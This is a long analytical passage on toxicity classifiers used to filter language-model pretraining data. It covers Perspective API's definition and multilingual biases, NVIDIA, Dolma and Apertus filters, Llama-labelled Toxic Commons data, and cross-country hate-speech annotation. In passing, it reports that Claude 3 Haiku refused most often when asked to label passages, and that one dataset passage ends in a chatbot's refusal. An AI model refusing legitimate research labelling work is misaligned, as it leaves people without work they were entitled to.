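Because the service was free and fast, researchers also used it for work that had little to do with comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) sorted 223 papers by how they used it. Researchers used it to filter training text for language models in 29 of the papers and to evaluate the models' output in 61.

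Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it stopped taking access requests in February 2026. Classifiers that other companies trained on Jigsaw's data will keep working, so its judgments will continue to affect training corpora after the service ends.

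### A definition written for comment sections

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". This matters to newspapers because one abusive reader can drive away others. But most web pages are not discussions. For example, a court judgment that quotes a death threat contains hostile language but has no discussion for readers to leave.

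The definition also doesn't specify which people would leave. The same remark could end a conversation in one country and pass unnoticed in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text evidently doesn't drive every reader away.

The people who labelled the training comments used a looser standard than the published definition. Under that definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling instructions required only one of these conditions. Labellers could therefore mark a comment as toxic if it was a crude joke that nobody minded or a polite remark that upset people.

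### Who labelled the comments, and in which languages

Perspective began with separate models for individual languages. In December 2021, Jigsaw added ten languages with a single multilingual model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes this model, which processes text as the bytes that encode its characters instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary. This helps it handle misspellings and comments that mix languages.

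The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, drawing equally on mC4 and on a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. Jigsaw then trained it to predict toxicity using 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean. The records were heavily skewed towards English.

The training examples came from comments that Perspective's users had sent to the service. Lees and colleagues say that Jigsaw translated this material into multiple languages and that human annotators labelled it. They do not say how much of each language's data was translated, or whether the annotators read the original or the translation. If most of the Korean examples began as English comments, the model learned to recognise English speakers' insults translated into Korean, and may have been trained on few that Koreans wrote.

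Jigsaw has published part of its labelling instructions but not the annotators' backgrounds. An American team wrote the definition of toxicity, but it is unclear whether Americans supplied all the labels. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can therefore measure the service's biases but cannot explain them. If the service scores a dialect as too toxic, the cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

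mC4's problems may also have affected the model. Lees and colleagues published their paper a year before Google corrected the word lists that had blocked over half of mC4's Chinese text, so the model probably learned from the depleted version. There is no obvious sign of damage in Jigsaw's own test, where Chinese did almost as well as English.

That test used comments from the service's traffic and measured AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. The table gives results for English and the test's six non-European languages or language varieties. The last column is one minus the AUC.

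| Language | AUC | Chance that a harmless comment scores higher than a toxic one |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| Chinese | 0.974 | 2.6% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.968 | 3.2% |
| Korean | 0.916 | 8.4% |
| Arabic | 0.908 | 9.2% |
| Japanese | 0.896 | 10.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.819 | 18.1% |

The model ranked comments in the wrong order about eight times as often in Indonesian as in English. But these figures measure agreement with Jigsaw's annotators on comments collected and labelled the same way as the training data. They don't show whether Indonesians in general would accept the labels, or how the model performs on news reports and medical pages.

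### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw describes the score as the probability that a reader would see the comment as toxic, but it adjusts the scores using a set of comments in which half are toxic. The share is far smaller on the web, so a score of 0.7 there is much weaker evidence of toxicity than a 70% probability would suggest.

Suppose the score *s* is an accurate probability for the balanced set, and a share *p* of web pages is toxic. The odds that a page with that score is toxic are:

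Odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If 2% of pages are toxic, a page that scores 0.7 has only a 4.5% chance of being toxic. At 0.9 the chance is 15.5%, and at 0.99 it is 67%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the score is accurate on the balanced set and that web pages resemble comments. Moderators can correct mistakes if they read flagged comments before acting, but a corpus filter usually deletes pages without anyone reading them.

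According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the service has also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation omits this limit. In English, that is roughly 80 to 90 words. If a builder submits a whole article without splitting it, the score may therefore reflect only the opening paragraph and not any abuse further down.

A limit in bytes would be even more uneven across scripts. Jigsaw trained its multilingual model on sequences of at most 512 bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese character or a Devanagari letter, as used in Hindi, takes three. If the live service applied the same limit, it would process about 512 characters of English but only about 170 of Hindi, or around 30 words.

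Scores also change over time because Jigsaw retrained its models without numbered versions that users could specify. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of English sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. A corpus builder who kept the same threshold could therefore remove much less text one year than the year before, even if the web had not changed.

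### Higher scores for German

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective gave German text higher scores than text in other languages. Among about 2.7 million tweets posted between 2018 and 2021 in 11 European countries, those from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median score more than three times that of tweets from the other eight.

This could have meant that people in those countries wrote ruder tweets. To check, the researchers collected German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, translated them into English with Argos Translate, and scored both versions.

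| German text | Median score | Comparison text | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland | 0.075 | Tweets from eight other European countries | 0.023 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines | 0.132 | Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines | 0.026 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines | 0.132 | The same German tweets in English translation | 0.012 |

In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the original typically scored 0.085 higher than its English translation. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their English translations.

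Machine translation can soften insults, which would lower the English scores. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and they report similar results without showing the figures. This check is stronger because softening would have lowered the German scores too. They also scored summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. The German summaries scored higher, although encyclopedia entries contain few insults in either language.

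The distribution of German scores suggests a technical fault. In most languages the scores formed a smooth curve, with many near zero and fewer at each higher level, but in German they clustered at particular values. The ten most common scores, matched to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of tweets from the German-speaking countries. Letters such as ä and ö were not the cause, since tweets without them had the same spikes and tweets in Swedish, which also uses them, had none. Two simple classifiers also failed to predict from a tweet's words whether it would receive one of the overrepresented scores.

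Stricter German annotators could raise scores, but would be unlikely to make thousands of different tweets receive exactly the same score. The spikes are therefore better evidence of linguistic error than of a difference in norms. They don't explain the whole gap, because most German tweets did not receive one of those scores, and some of the rest could come from the labels.

Nogara and colleagues also report that tweets with higher German scores had larger gaps between their German and English scores, with a correlation of 0.9. They conclude that the service overrates the most toxic German tweets by the largest amount. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap almost equals the German score and the two rise together whatever the cause. The same pattern would appear if translation removed the insults from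 abusive tweets.

### One threshold for German and English

A filter removes only the texts with the highest scores, and differences between languages there can be much larger than the typical 0.085. Most tweets score far below 0.7, a threshold that Jigsaw has recommended, in either language. At that threshold, Nogara and colleagues found that a filter would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across the range of thresholds, the median increase was about 430%, or slightly more than five times as many.

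The exact multiple at 0.7 is uncertain. The median English score was 0.012, so probably very few of the 10,000 translations reached the threshold, and a handful more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. If the tenfold figure held on web pages, a threshold that removed 0.3% of English pages would remove 3% of German pages with the same content. This would probably affect mostly forums and blogs, because the Wikipedia summaries in both languages scored close to zero.

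Raising the German threshold would reduce false positives but could let through more antisemitic messages that use coded language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of German Telegram messages, also described by Nogara and colleagues, in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Replacing openly hostile words with well-known antisemitic codes lowered the scores substantially.

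Nogara and colleagues scored the tweets from 11 countries in September 2022 and the other texts in late 2023. Later retraining of Perspective may have changed the scores. Their paper does not include a response from Jigsaw.

### Results outside Europe

Nogara and colleagues also scored about 10,000 Wikipedia summaries in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and found no unusual spikes. This rules out the fault seen in German for these three languages, but Perspective could still score text in them too high or too low without producing spikes. The summaries covered different subjects from the English and German ones, so comparing their scores can't establish whether equivalent text would receive the same score.

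Perspective may also have used different models for the two groups of languages. Jigsaw tested its 2021 model mainly on languages that did not yet have a satisfactory one. The test included Arabic, Chinese and Japanese but not German, so German probably already had its own model. Jigsaw said the launch did not affect existing languages, though it planned to move them to the new model over time. The German spikes could therefore come from a defect in one older model, in which case the clean results in other languages would be little evidence of how well that model worked.

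Hartmann and colleagues cite an error in the opposite direction for Hindi, where an abusive word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove a text consisting only of the English word but keep one consisting only of the Hindi word. One example can't establish an error rate, and this one is from 2021, so it may predate the multilingual model. But it shows that a language can have a low average score because the classifier misses its insults.

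Jigsaw's own tests found false positives in Korean and Japanese. Native speakers wrote sentence templates in 12 languages, and Jigsaw filled the gaps with words for different groups of people. For each group, it compared the model's scores for harmless sentences that mentioned the group with its scores for toxic sentences that did not. The model had learned to associate the words meaning "homosexual" in Korean (동성애자) and Japanese (同性愛者) with abuse, so it separated the two sets of sentences no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5 or less).

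These are linguistic errors, like the negation failures in Multilingual HateCheck. A filter that makes this kind of error on web text could remove health advice, news about court cases and pages that gay Koreans write about their own lives.

Lees and colleagues acknowledge these results and say more work is needed to reduce bias. They also warn that flaws in the training data, including annotators' biases, can lead to discriminatory models, and they describe automatic classifiers as working alongside human moderators. Jigsaw had earlier disclosed that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in English, and it held a public competition to reduce such errors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because of this openness. Competing services that publish less may have the same faults or worse.

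### Jigsaw's labels in other companies' filters

Some corpus builders score text with Perspective directly. Hartmann and colleagues name Google and DeepMind among the companies that have reported doing so. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) report in *Data, Data Everywhere* that researchers at NVIDIA used Perspective to remove Reddit conversations that scored 0.5 or more. But Perspective limits how many texts a user can submit, and the researchers judged that it could not handle billions of web pages.

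NVIDIA therefore trained a substitute on 320,000 human-labeled comments from two public Jigsaw datasets, so it learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity without copying Perspective's scores. On 50,000 documents from Common Crawl, its scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.8. This is close agreement, but it leaves about a third of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. On 500 documents that NVIDIA had people label, its classifier had an AUC of 0.83 and Perspective had 0.85. Both figures are well below the 0.97 or so that Jigsaw reported for English comments, which suggests that web pages are harder to judge, though the two tests also used different annotators.

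Parmar and colleagues do not say whether they ran the classifier on non-English pages. Their collection had web text in 52 languages besides English, but the comments in the two Jigsaw datasets and the text used to train the underlying model were in English, so a score for a Thai page would mean very little.

Even in English, the classifier gave high toxicity scores to many pages worth keeping. The researchers sorted web pages by subject and found that "sensitive subjects", such as war and protest, had the third-highest share of well-written pages. Most were news articles, yet this category also had high toxicity scores. The classifier may have learned that words about killing and ethnic groups often occur in abusive comments, but journalists use the same words to report attacks. A strict threshold could leave a model with less text about countries at war.

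NVIDIA trained a separate classifier to rate pages as high, medium or low quality. The company instructed annotators to mark any text with profane, pornographic or toxic content as low quality, however well it was written. A corpus builder who used only the quality classifier would still be filtering for toxicity, based on what those annotators considered profane.

Dolma is an English pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. To filter it, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) trained two light classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One detects hate and the other detects obscene or sexual content. Like IT5's word filter, Dolma's filter removes single sentences and keeps the rest of the page.

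The team tested two thresholds by training small language models on the text each one kept. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. A third of the English web is very unlikely to be toxic, so most of the text removed at the lower threshold was probably acceptable. Even so, models trained on what remained generally did better in tests of reading and common-sense reasoning.

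One possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects informal writing. Wikipedia's discussion pages contain arguments between editors, and a conversational sentence might score slightly higher without being offensive. Removing such sentences would make the remaining text more formal, which could help a model pass tests written in that style, but it would also remove much of the everyday speech in which dialects differ from standard English. Soldaini and colleagues chose the higher threshold because they needed three trillion tokens and the lower one removed too much.

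Dolma contains only English, but its pages can come from any country. Their writers may use words differently from the Wikipedia editors whose comments trained the filter. Hartmann and colleagues report that even within the United States, Perspective disproportionately flags African American English, as C4's word list did. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity has no single definition and that existing classifiers discriminate against minorities.

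In 2020, Jigsaw ran a competition to detect toxic comments in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, but supplied labelled training comments only in English, which many competitors translated. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify, an open-source classifier in seven languages, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify uses data from this and two other Jigsaw competitions, so a corpus builder in Turkey who chose it to avoid depending on Google would still be using Google's definition of toxicity.

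### The same tool as filter and measure

Researchers often measure how toxic a language model is by giving it the beginning of a text, letting it write the rest and scoring the result with Perspective. If the model's builders also used Perspective to filter the training data, this method can't reveal the filter's mistakes. For example, if the filter removes harmless pages about gay life and keeps coded racial abuse, the model may write little about gay life and more coded abuse, and Perspective will still give it a low toxicity score.

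A similar problem affects comparisons between languages. PolygloToxicityPrompts, a set of 425,000 text openings from the web in 17 languages, used Perspective to score text. According to Dan and colleagues' summary, it found that models tend to be more toxic in languages with less available text. This may be true, since developers do less safety training in those languages. But Perspective was trained on fewer examples in languages other than English, so its errors may also be greater in languages with less text.

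A language's average toxicity score depends on both what people or models wrote and how the classifier responds to that language. The German vaccine tweets had a median score 11 times that of their English translations. Both sets expressed the same opinions from the same people, but a researcher comparing only the medians might conclude that German speakers were far more abusive.

Published comparisons may already contain this mistake. Nogara and colleagues cite one study of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, which found German and Portuguese Telegram messages more toxic than English ones. Another, of comments on a far-right platform, found that the German site deutschland.de attracted the second most toxic comments of any website. Either difference may be real, but the classifier's fault could account for some of it. The bias isn't visible in every study. In an analysis of YouTube comments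 that used Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity, 5.4% of German comments passed the threshold, compared with 6.3% from the United Kingdom and 2.7% from France. Nogara and colleagues tested only the general toxicity score, so the fault may not affect Perspective's other scores.

Subtracting an average error from each language, as the NLLB team did using the Bible, could lower the German scores but would not reveal coded antisemitism or the insults missed in Hindi. A better check is to have native speakers judge some of the text. Dan and colleagues describe RTP-LX, a test in 28 languages with prompts that people adapted to each language and native speakers labelled for harm. Comparing Perspective's scores with such labels would show where they disagree.

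Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so researchers will be able to recheck old results after the service closes. The archive can't provide scores for new translations, so anyone who wants to repeat the German experiment in Korean or Indonesian must already have access to the service and finish by December 31.

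## Apertus: removing the top 5% of scores in each language

Apertus is a family of open language models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It passed four million downloads after a year, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Its builders published their data recipe, code and toxicity classifiers, so outsiders can trace the filter back to the labels behind it. For eight of the filter's nine languages, those labels came from Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta.

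### Nine classifiers for 1,811 languages

The non-English web text in the Apertus pretraining corpus came from FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages in 1,811 languages. To filter the corpus, the team trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

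Each classifier first uses XLM-RoBERTa, Meta's multilingual model, to turn a page's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small two-layer neural network then turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained only the small network and left XLM-RoBERTa unchanged.

Most of the labelled examples were harmless, so the team discarded harmless ones until each language had as many toxic examples as harmless ones. It set aside 10% of the remaining examples and chose the version of each classifier that was most accurate on those. It then scored the web pages and removed the 5% with the highest scores in each language.

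Going by the list of nine, at least 1,802 languages had no toxicity classifier, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they applied quality and toxicity filtering to the 20 languages with the most text, which seems to contradict that list. But Fan's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifiers used in Apertus Pretraining* lists classifiers for only the same nine languages, so the other 11 probably had just a quality filter. Even if all 20 had a toxicity filter, 1,791 languages did not.

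Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they stopped at 20 languages because the amount of web text drops off quickly in smaller languages. This makes sense for Romansh, but Russian and Japanese have more web text than Dutch or Polish. The team more likely left them out because it had no labelled examples in those languages.

The team also did not apply the filter to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, two English collections that other classifiers had already selected for educational content. These collections supplied all the general English web text in the first, fourth and fifth of the larger model's five training stages. German pages, by contrast, had to pass a toxicity classifier to be used at any stage.

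### Two million passages labelled by Llama

The labels for every language except Chinese came from Toxic Commons, a dataset from the Paris company PleIAs. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, took two million passages from 13 collections of out-of-copyright books and newspapers. A quarter came from American books and newspapers, and the rest were in French, German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin.

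PleIAs wanted to clean old texts, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, for training, and found that an existing toxicity classifier handled them badly. It scored a Bible passage about which animals to eat at 0.99 and a French text in capital letters about a church bell at 0.97. Scanning errors and archaic language probably contributed to these mistakes.

Arnett and colleagues had a language model score every passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A score of 1 meant that the passage implied a biased belief or suggested violence indirectly, 2 that it clearly expressed bias, and 3 that it openly promoted hatred or called for violence. They told the model to judge implicit bias, not the amount of vulgar language.

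They tried three models for this job, all from American companies. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. They chose Llama 3.1 because its scores were closest to those of human annotators and because anyone can download it and repeat the work. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the blog post announcing the dataset, specifies the 8-billion-parameter version, which was small even in 2024.

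PleIAs then trained its own classifier, Celadon, to imitate Llama's scores. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama. In a test, Celadon missed 23% of the passages that Llama had scored above zero for race and origin, and flagged 2.3% of those it had scored zero. The Apertus team trained its own classifiers on the same Llama scores instead of using Celadon.

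Toxic Commons contains no Chinese, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues used SWSR for the Chinese classifier. SWSR is a 2021 dataset of Chinese comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality. The classifier may therefore be poor at recognising racism or threats, and a high score in Chinese does not mean the same as a high score in French.

### A lower bar for calling a passage toxic

PleIAs and the Apertus team used different thresholds for toxicity. PleIAs added up the five scores, for a maximum of 15. It treated a total of 0 to 3 as no toxicity, unless all 3 points came from one category, and labeled text "toxic" only at 7 or more. It set this threshold high because it expected both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive.

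Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted any total above zero as toxic because they had few toxic examples to train on. One of PleIAs's human annotators scored an old newspaper account of a baby found in a yard 1 for violence, but noted that the text was "not toxic or offensive". The Apertus rule would count that text as a toxic example.

The table shows the number of passages in Celadon's training set that Llama scored above zero. PleIAs balanced this set so that about half of its 640,808 passages had a total score above zero.

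| Category | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | All above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and abuse | 134,426 | 68,312 | 29,495 | 232,233 |
| Religion | 34,408 | 34,675 | 8,831 | 77,914 |
| Gender and sexuality | 29,490 | 16,048 | 1,400 | 46,938 |
| Race and origin | 13,512 | 18,178 | 10,874 | 42,564 |
| Disability | 10,096 | 2,949 | 325 | 13,370 |

About 72% of the passages with a total score above zero had points for violence. At least 44% had points only for violence, since the other four categories together cover at most 56%. The Apertus team balanced its training sets in a similar way, so its proportions were probably close to these.

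Arnett and colleagues found that Llama was very sensitive to any description of violent events. The Apertus classifiers may therefore have learned mainly to recognise writing about violence. On Fan's download page, a test sentence containing the words "this is a violent content!!" scores 0.97, although it doesn't threaten anyone. One sentence is weak evidence, but if the classifiers treat web pages the same way, the top 5% will include war reporting, court news and history.

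Toxic Commons has no category for pornography, the main target of the ROOTS filter, and Llama's instructions are to disregard vulgar language. An obscene page that contains no bias or descriptions of violence could therefore get a low score.

### What the human check covered

Arnett and colleagues compared the models' scores with human scores for 15 passages, though their appendix prints 17. All of them came from historical American newspapers. They published no human check of the labels in French, German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese or Dutch, and say they could not afford to have people verify all the annotations.

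Even the English reference scores contain mistakes. The appendix attributes the scores for three passages to the word "Chinaman", which appears in none of them. A report about a fight between shopkeepers and four Native American men has a human score of 0 for bias about origin in one appendix and 2 in another. Llama gave the same report 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence. Arnett and colleagues print both human and Llama scores for only one other passage, and those match exactly.

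Some of Llama's explanations misread the text. One newspaper column complained that the federal government gave nearly all its senior posts to northerners. Llama scored it 3 for racial discrimination, partly on the grounds that the column implied northerners were better qualified, which reverses the column's argument. The column also contains a racist remark about Black officeholders, so the high score may be right for a different reason.

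Another passage that Llama scored 3, this time for violence, describes police trying to stop an attack by white supremacists. Arnett and colleagues list it among their newspaper examples, but it mentions social media and a man who was "radicalized online", so it cannot come from a historical newspaper. A third passage stops partway and switches to a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model seems to have written or altered some of the text before Llama labelled it.

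Other scores involve value judgments. A human annotator gave the maximum score for gender bias to an old newspaper column that recommended skipping and tennis to help women stay slim. Many readers would find the column dated but not hateful. The instructions for Llama also count promoting "beliefs of religious superiority" as discrimination, so a sermon that presents its own faith as the only true one could score above zero, though someone from a devout community might consider it ordinary worship.

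### How a European filter could carry American judgments

PleIAs wrote the instructions in Paris, and a Swiss team trained the final classifiers, but Llama labeled whether each of 100,000 Polish passages implied contempt for a group of people. If its labels matched those an American reader would give, the Polish classifier was trained to reproduce an American reader's judgments, which were then applied to modern Polish websites.

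How far this happened is unclear. Meta trained Llama on text from many countries, and its judgments may not match those of Americans in general. PleIAs, not Meta, chose the categories, the scale and the instruction about religious superiority. The Toxic Commons team was also partly American, since one of its two lead authors also worked at the University of California San Diego and the other at Gray Swan AI. Separating these influences would require Polish speakers to score the same passages without seeing Llama's answers. Arnett and colleagues collected independent human scores only in English, for the small set of newspaper passages.

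The accuracy figures for the Apertus classifiers are not enough to settle the question either. Fan reports the following results on held-out examples, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 94.6% |
| German | 82.6% |
| French | 82.3% |
| Italian | 82.2% |
| Spanish | 81.6% |
| Polish | 81.2% |
| Dutch | 80.9% |
| English | 80.1% |
| Chinese | 79.6% |

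In most languages, the classifier disagreed with about one label in five. English had one of the lowest scores, so these results don't suggest that the filter works best in English. Except in Chinese, the scores measure agreement with Llama's labels for old books and newspapers, so a classifier that matched every label, including Llama's mistakes, would score 100%. Fan does not explain why the Portuguese score is much higher. The toxic and harmless Portuguese passages may be easy to tell apart because they differ in some obvious way, such as subject.

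Another problem is that the Apertus classifiers were trained on passages from old books, then applied directly to web pages. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the PleIAs collection that Celadon was built to clean, warns that Celadon, trained on the same passages, may not work on web text without adaptation. Books from the 19th century contain plenty of racism, but not the slang or coded terms that people use to insult each other online. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report having speakers read the pages that the filter removed or kept.

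### What a 5% quota removes

Removing a fixed share of pages causes errors even if the classifier is perfect. Let *p* be the share of a language's pages that are toxic and *q* the share that the filter removes. Suppose that the classifier gives every toxic page a higher score than any acceptable one. If *p* is smaller than *q*, the filter removes all the toxic pages and fills the rest of the quota with acceptable ones:

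False-positive rate = (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is larger than *q*, the quota runs out before the toxic pages do:

False-negative rate = (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*

If a language has 100,000 pages and 2% of them are toxic, a 5% quota removes all 2,000 toxic pages and 3,000 acceptable ones. Those 3,000 pages are 3% of the corpus, and the false-positive rate is 3,000 ÷ 98,000, or about 3.1%. In a language with the same number of pages where 10% are toxic, the quota removes 5,000 toxic pages and no acceptable ones, but leaves the other 5,000 toxic pages. The filter makes no mistakes only if exactly 5% of the pages are toxic.

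A real classifier ranks some pages wrongly. Because the quota is fixed, the filter removes one more acceptable page for each toxic page it misses. If only 1,200 of the 2,000 toxic pages in the first language reach the top 5%, the filter still removes 5,000 pages, so 3,800 of them are acceptable.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not explain why they chose 5%, nor do they estimate how much of the web is toxic in each language. The removal rate can't be used to compare toxicity across languages, because it is set at 5% for all of them.

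The 5% toxicity cut was small compared with other cuts to the same corpus. In the 20 languages with the most text, a separate quality filter kept only the best third of FineWeb-2 pages early in training and the best tenth later. It favoured structured, knowledge-rich writing, so it probably removed some abusive comments along with much harmless conversation. Excluding sites whose owners had opted out of AI training removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

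### A quota compared with one shared threshold

The alternative is to remove every page that scores above one shared threshold, such as 0.7, in every language. The table compares the two methods in three invented languages, A, B and C, with 100,000 pages each. The classifier ranks pages perfectly within each language, and in A and B only toxic pages score above the shared threshold. In C, the classifier scores every page too high, which pushes 8,000 acceptable pages over the threshold.

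| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Toxic pages removed by the 5% quota | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable pages removed by the 5% quota | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Toxic pages removed by the shared threshold | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable pages removed by the shared threshold | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

The shared threshold is better when scores are comparable across languages, because it removes more pages in languages where more of them are toxic. Otherwise the quota is safer, because raising every score in a language by the same amount doesn't change how its pages rank, and so doesn't change which ones are removed. The quota would have prevented inflated scores like those from Perspective API from causing German pages to be removed at a much higher rate than English ones.

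Apertus had good reason not to use a shared threshold, because its nine classifiers were each trained on a separate dataset and a score of 0.7 in Dutch might not mean the same as 0.7 in Chinese. Like Perspective's scores, these would also probably overstate the risk of toxicity in web text, because half of the classifiers' training examples were toxic.

Builders who use a quota also know in advance how much text they will lose. With a score threshold, a small change in the cutoff can greatly change the amount removed. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered C4 using Perspective scores. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the pages, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%.

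A third option is to have speakers set a threshold for each language, as BigScience did for ROOTS. Dutch speakers might find that nearly all pages in the top 1% of scores are toxic but most of those between 1% and 5% are acceptable. The builders could then remove 1% in Dutch and a different share in Polish. With only nine languages, a few hundred pages in each would be enough for a rough estimate.

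### The same filter in Apertus 1.5

The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes it as a further-trained version of the original model, so the effects of the first filter may still be present. The filter also remains in use. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required under EU law, again describes classifiers that use XLM-RoBERTa embeddings and labels from Toxic Commons.

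The institute lists the filter under "removal of illegal content", a heading from the European Commission's form. The classifiers contain no information about what is illegal in any country. Most racist or sexist remarks that would score 1 are lawful in Europe, as are news reports about violence. Some illegal material, such as an advertisement for stolen passwords, contains neither bias nor violence.

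### Builders who remove less

PleIAs uses its own labels to revise text rather than delete it. A language model adds a content warning to mildly toxic passages and rewrites the worst ones, about 1% of the total. *Detoxifying the Commons* explains that out-of-copyright text is already scarce and that filters tend to remove writing by or about minorities, as Dodge and colleagues found in C4. Rewriting avoids losing text, but Llama then determines both what counts as offensive and what replaces it.

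FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb-2, removes pages from websites on the French UT1 blocklist. Arnett and colleagues note that this reduces pornography but does not directly address other kinds of toxic text. For its smaller languages, Apertus used FineWeb-2 without adding any quality or toxicity filter. This avoids false positives from a classifier that might not work well in the language, but leaves in any abusive text FineWeb-2 contains.

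Some developers add a classifier only after simpler filters prove insufficient. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes a pair of European models whose training data was first filtered with simple rules and perplexity scores. The resulting model still produced more toxic text than its developers wanted, so for the last two trillion tokens of training they added a classifier that detects adult content. They credit this filter and later instruction training with lowering toxicity, but they measured the result with Perspective in five European languages, including German, for which its scores are unreliable.

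In Japan, the *LLM-jp* (2024) project had people label Japanese texts as toxic, harmless, or containing a toxic expression without being toxic. The last category would suit a news report quoting a slur. The project found 1,114 of the texts with a classifier trained on Japanese examples that Perspective, an American tool, had scored above 0.3, so insults that Perspective misses were less likely to reach the annotators. The project had not yet used the labels to filter the corpora for its first two generations of models, and it planned to study how consistent the labels were.

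## Do people in different countries call the same text offensive?

People often disagree about whether a text is offensive, both between countries and within them. To tell national differences from personal ones, researchers need to show the same text to several people in each country. Two large experiments did this with English posts, so translation errors can't explain the disagreement.

### CREHate: the same posts in five countries

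Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to label 1,580 online posts as hate or not. In the resulting dataset, CREHate, 980 posts came from an older collection that mostly reflects American users. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, with 150 from each country except the United States. The team found these by searching for groups that local people named as common targets of abuse, and for hateful words used about those groups.

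The 1,061 annotators were nationals of the country they represented and had spent most of their lives there. Five annotators from each country voted on each post, and the majority vote became that country's label. The annotators used a definition of hate speech that covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, but not ordinary rudeness.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. Each pair of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts.

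These figures alone don't show that nationality matters, because each panel has only five people. If 60% of a country's population considers a post hateful, a panel of five will call it hateful 68% of the time. Two panels from that country would therefore give the post different labels 43% of the time.

To allow for this, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 votes on each post and drew two groups of five at random, ignoring nationality. They compared the groups' majority votes across the whole dataset and repeated the process 100,000 times.

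| Panels compared | Posts given the same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and the UK | 83.7% |
| UK and the US | about 82% |
| Two random groups | about 81% |
| Average of the ten country pairs | 78.8% |
| UK and Singapore | about 77% |
| South Africa and Singapore | 74.0% |

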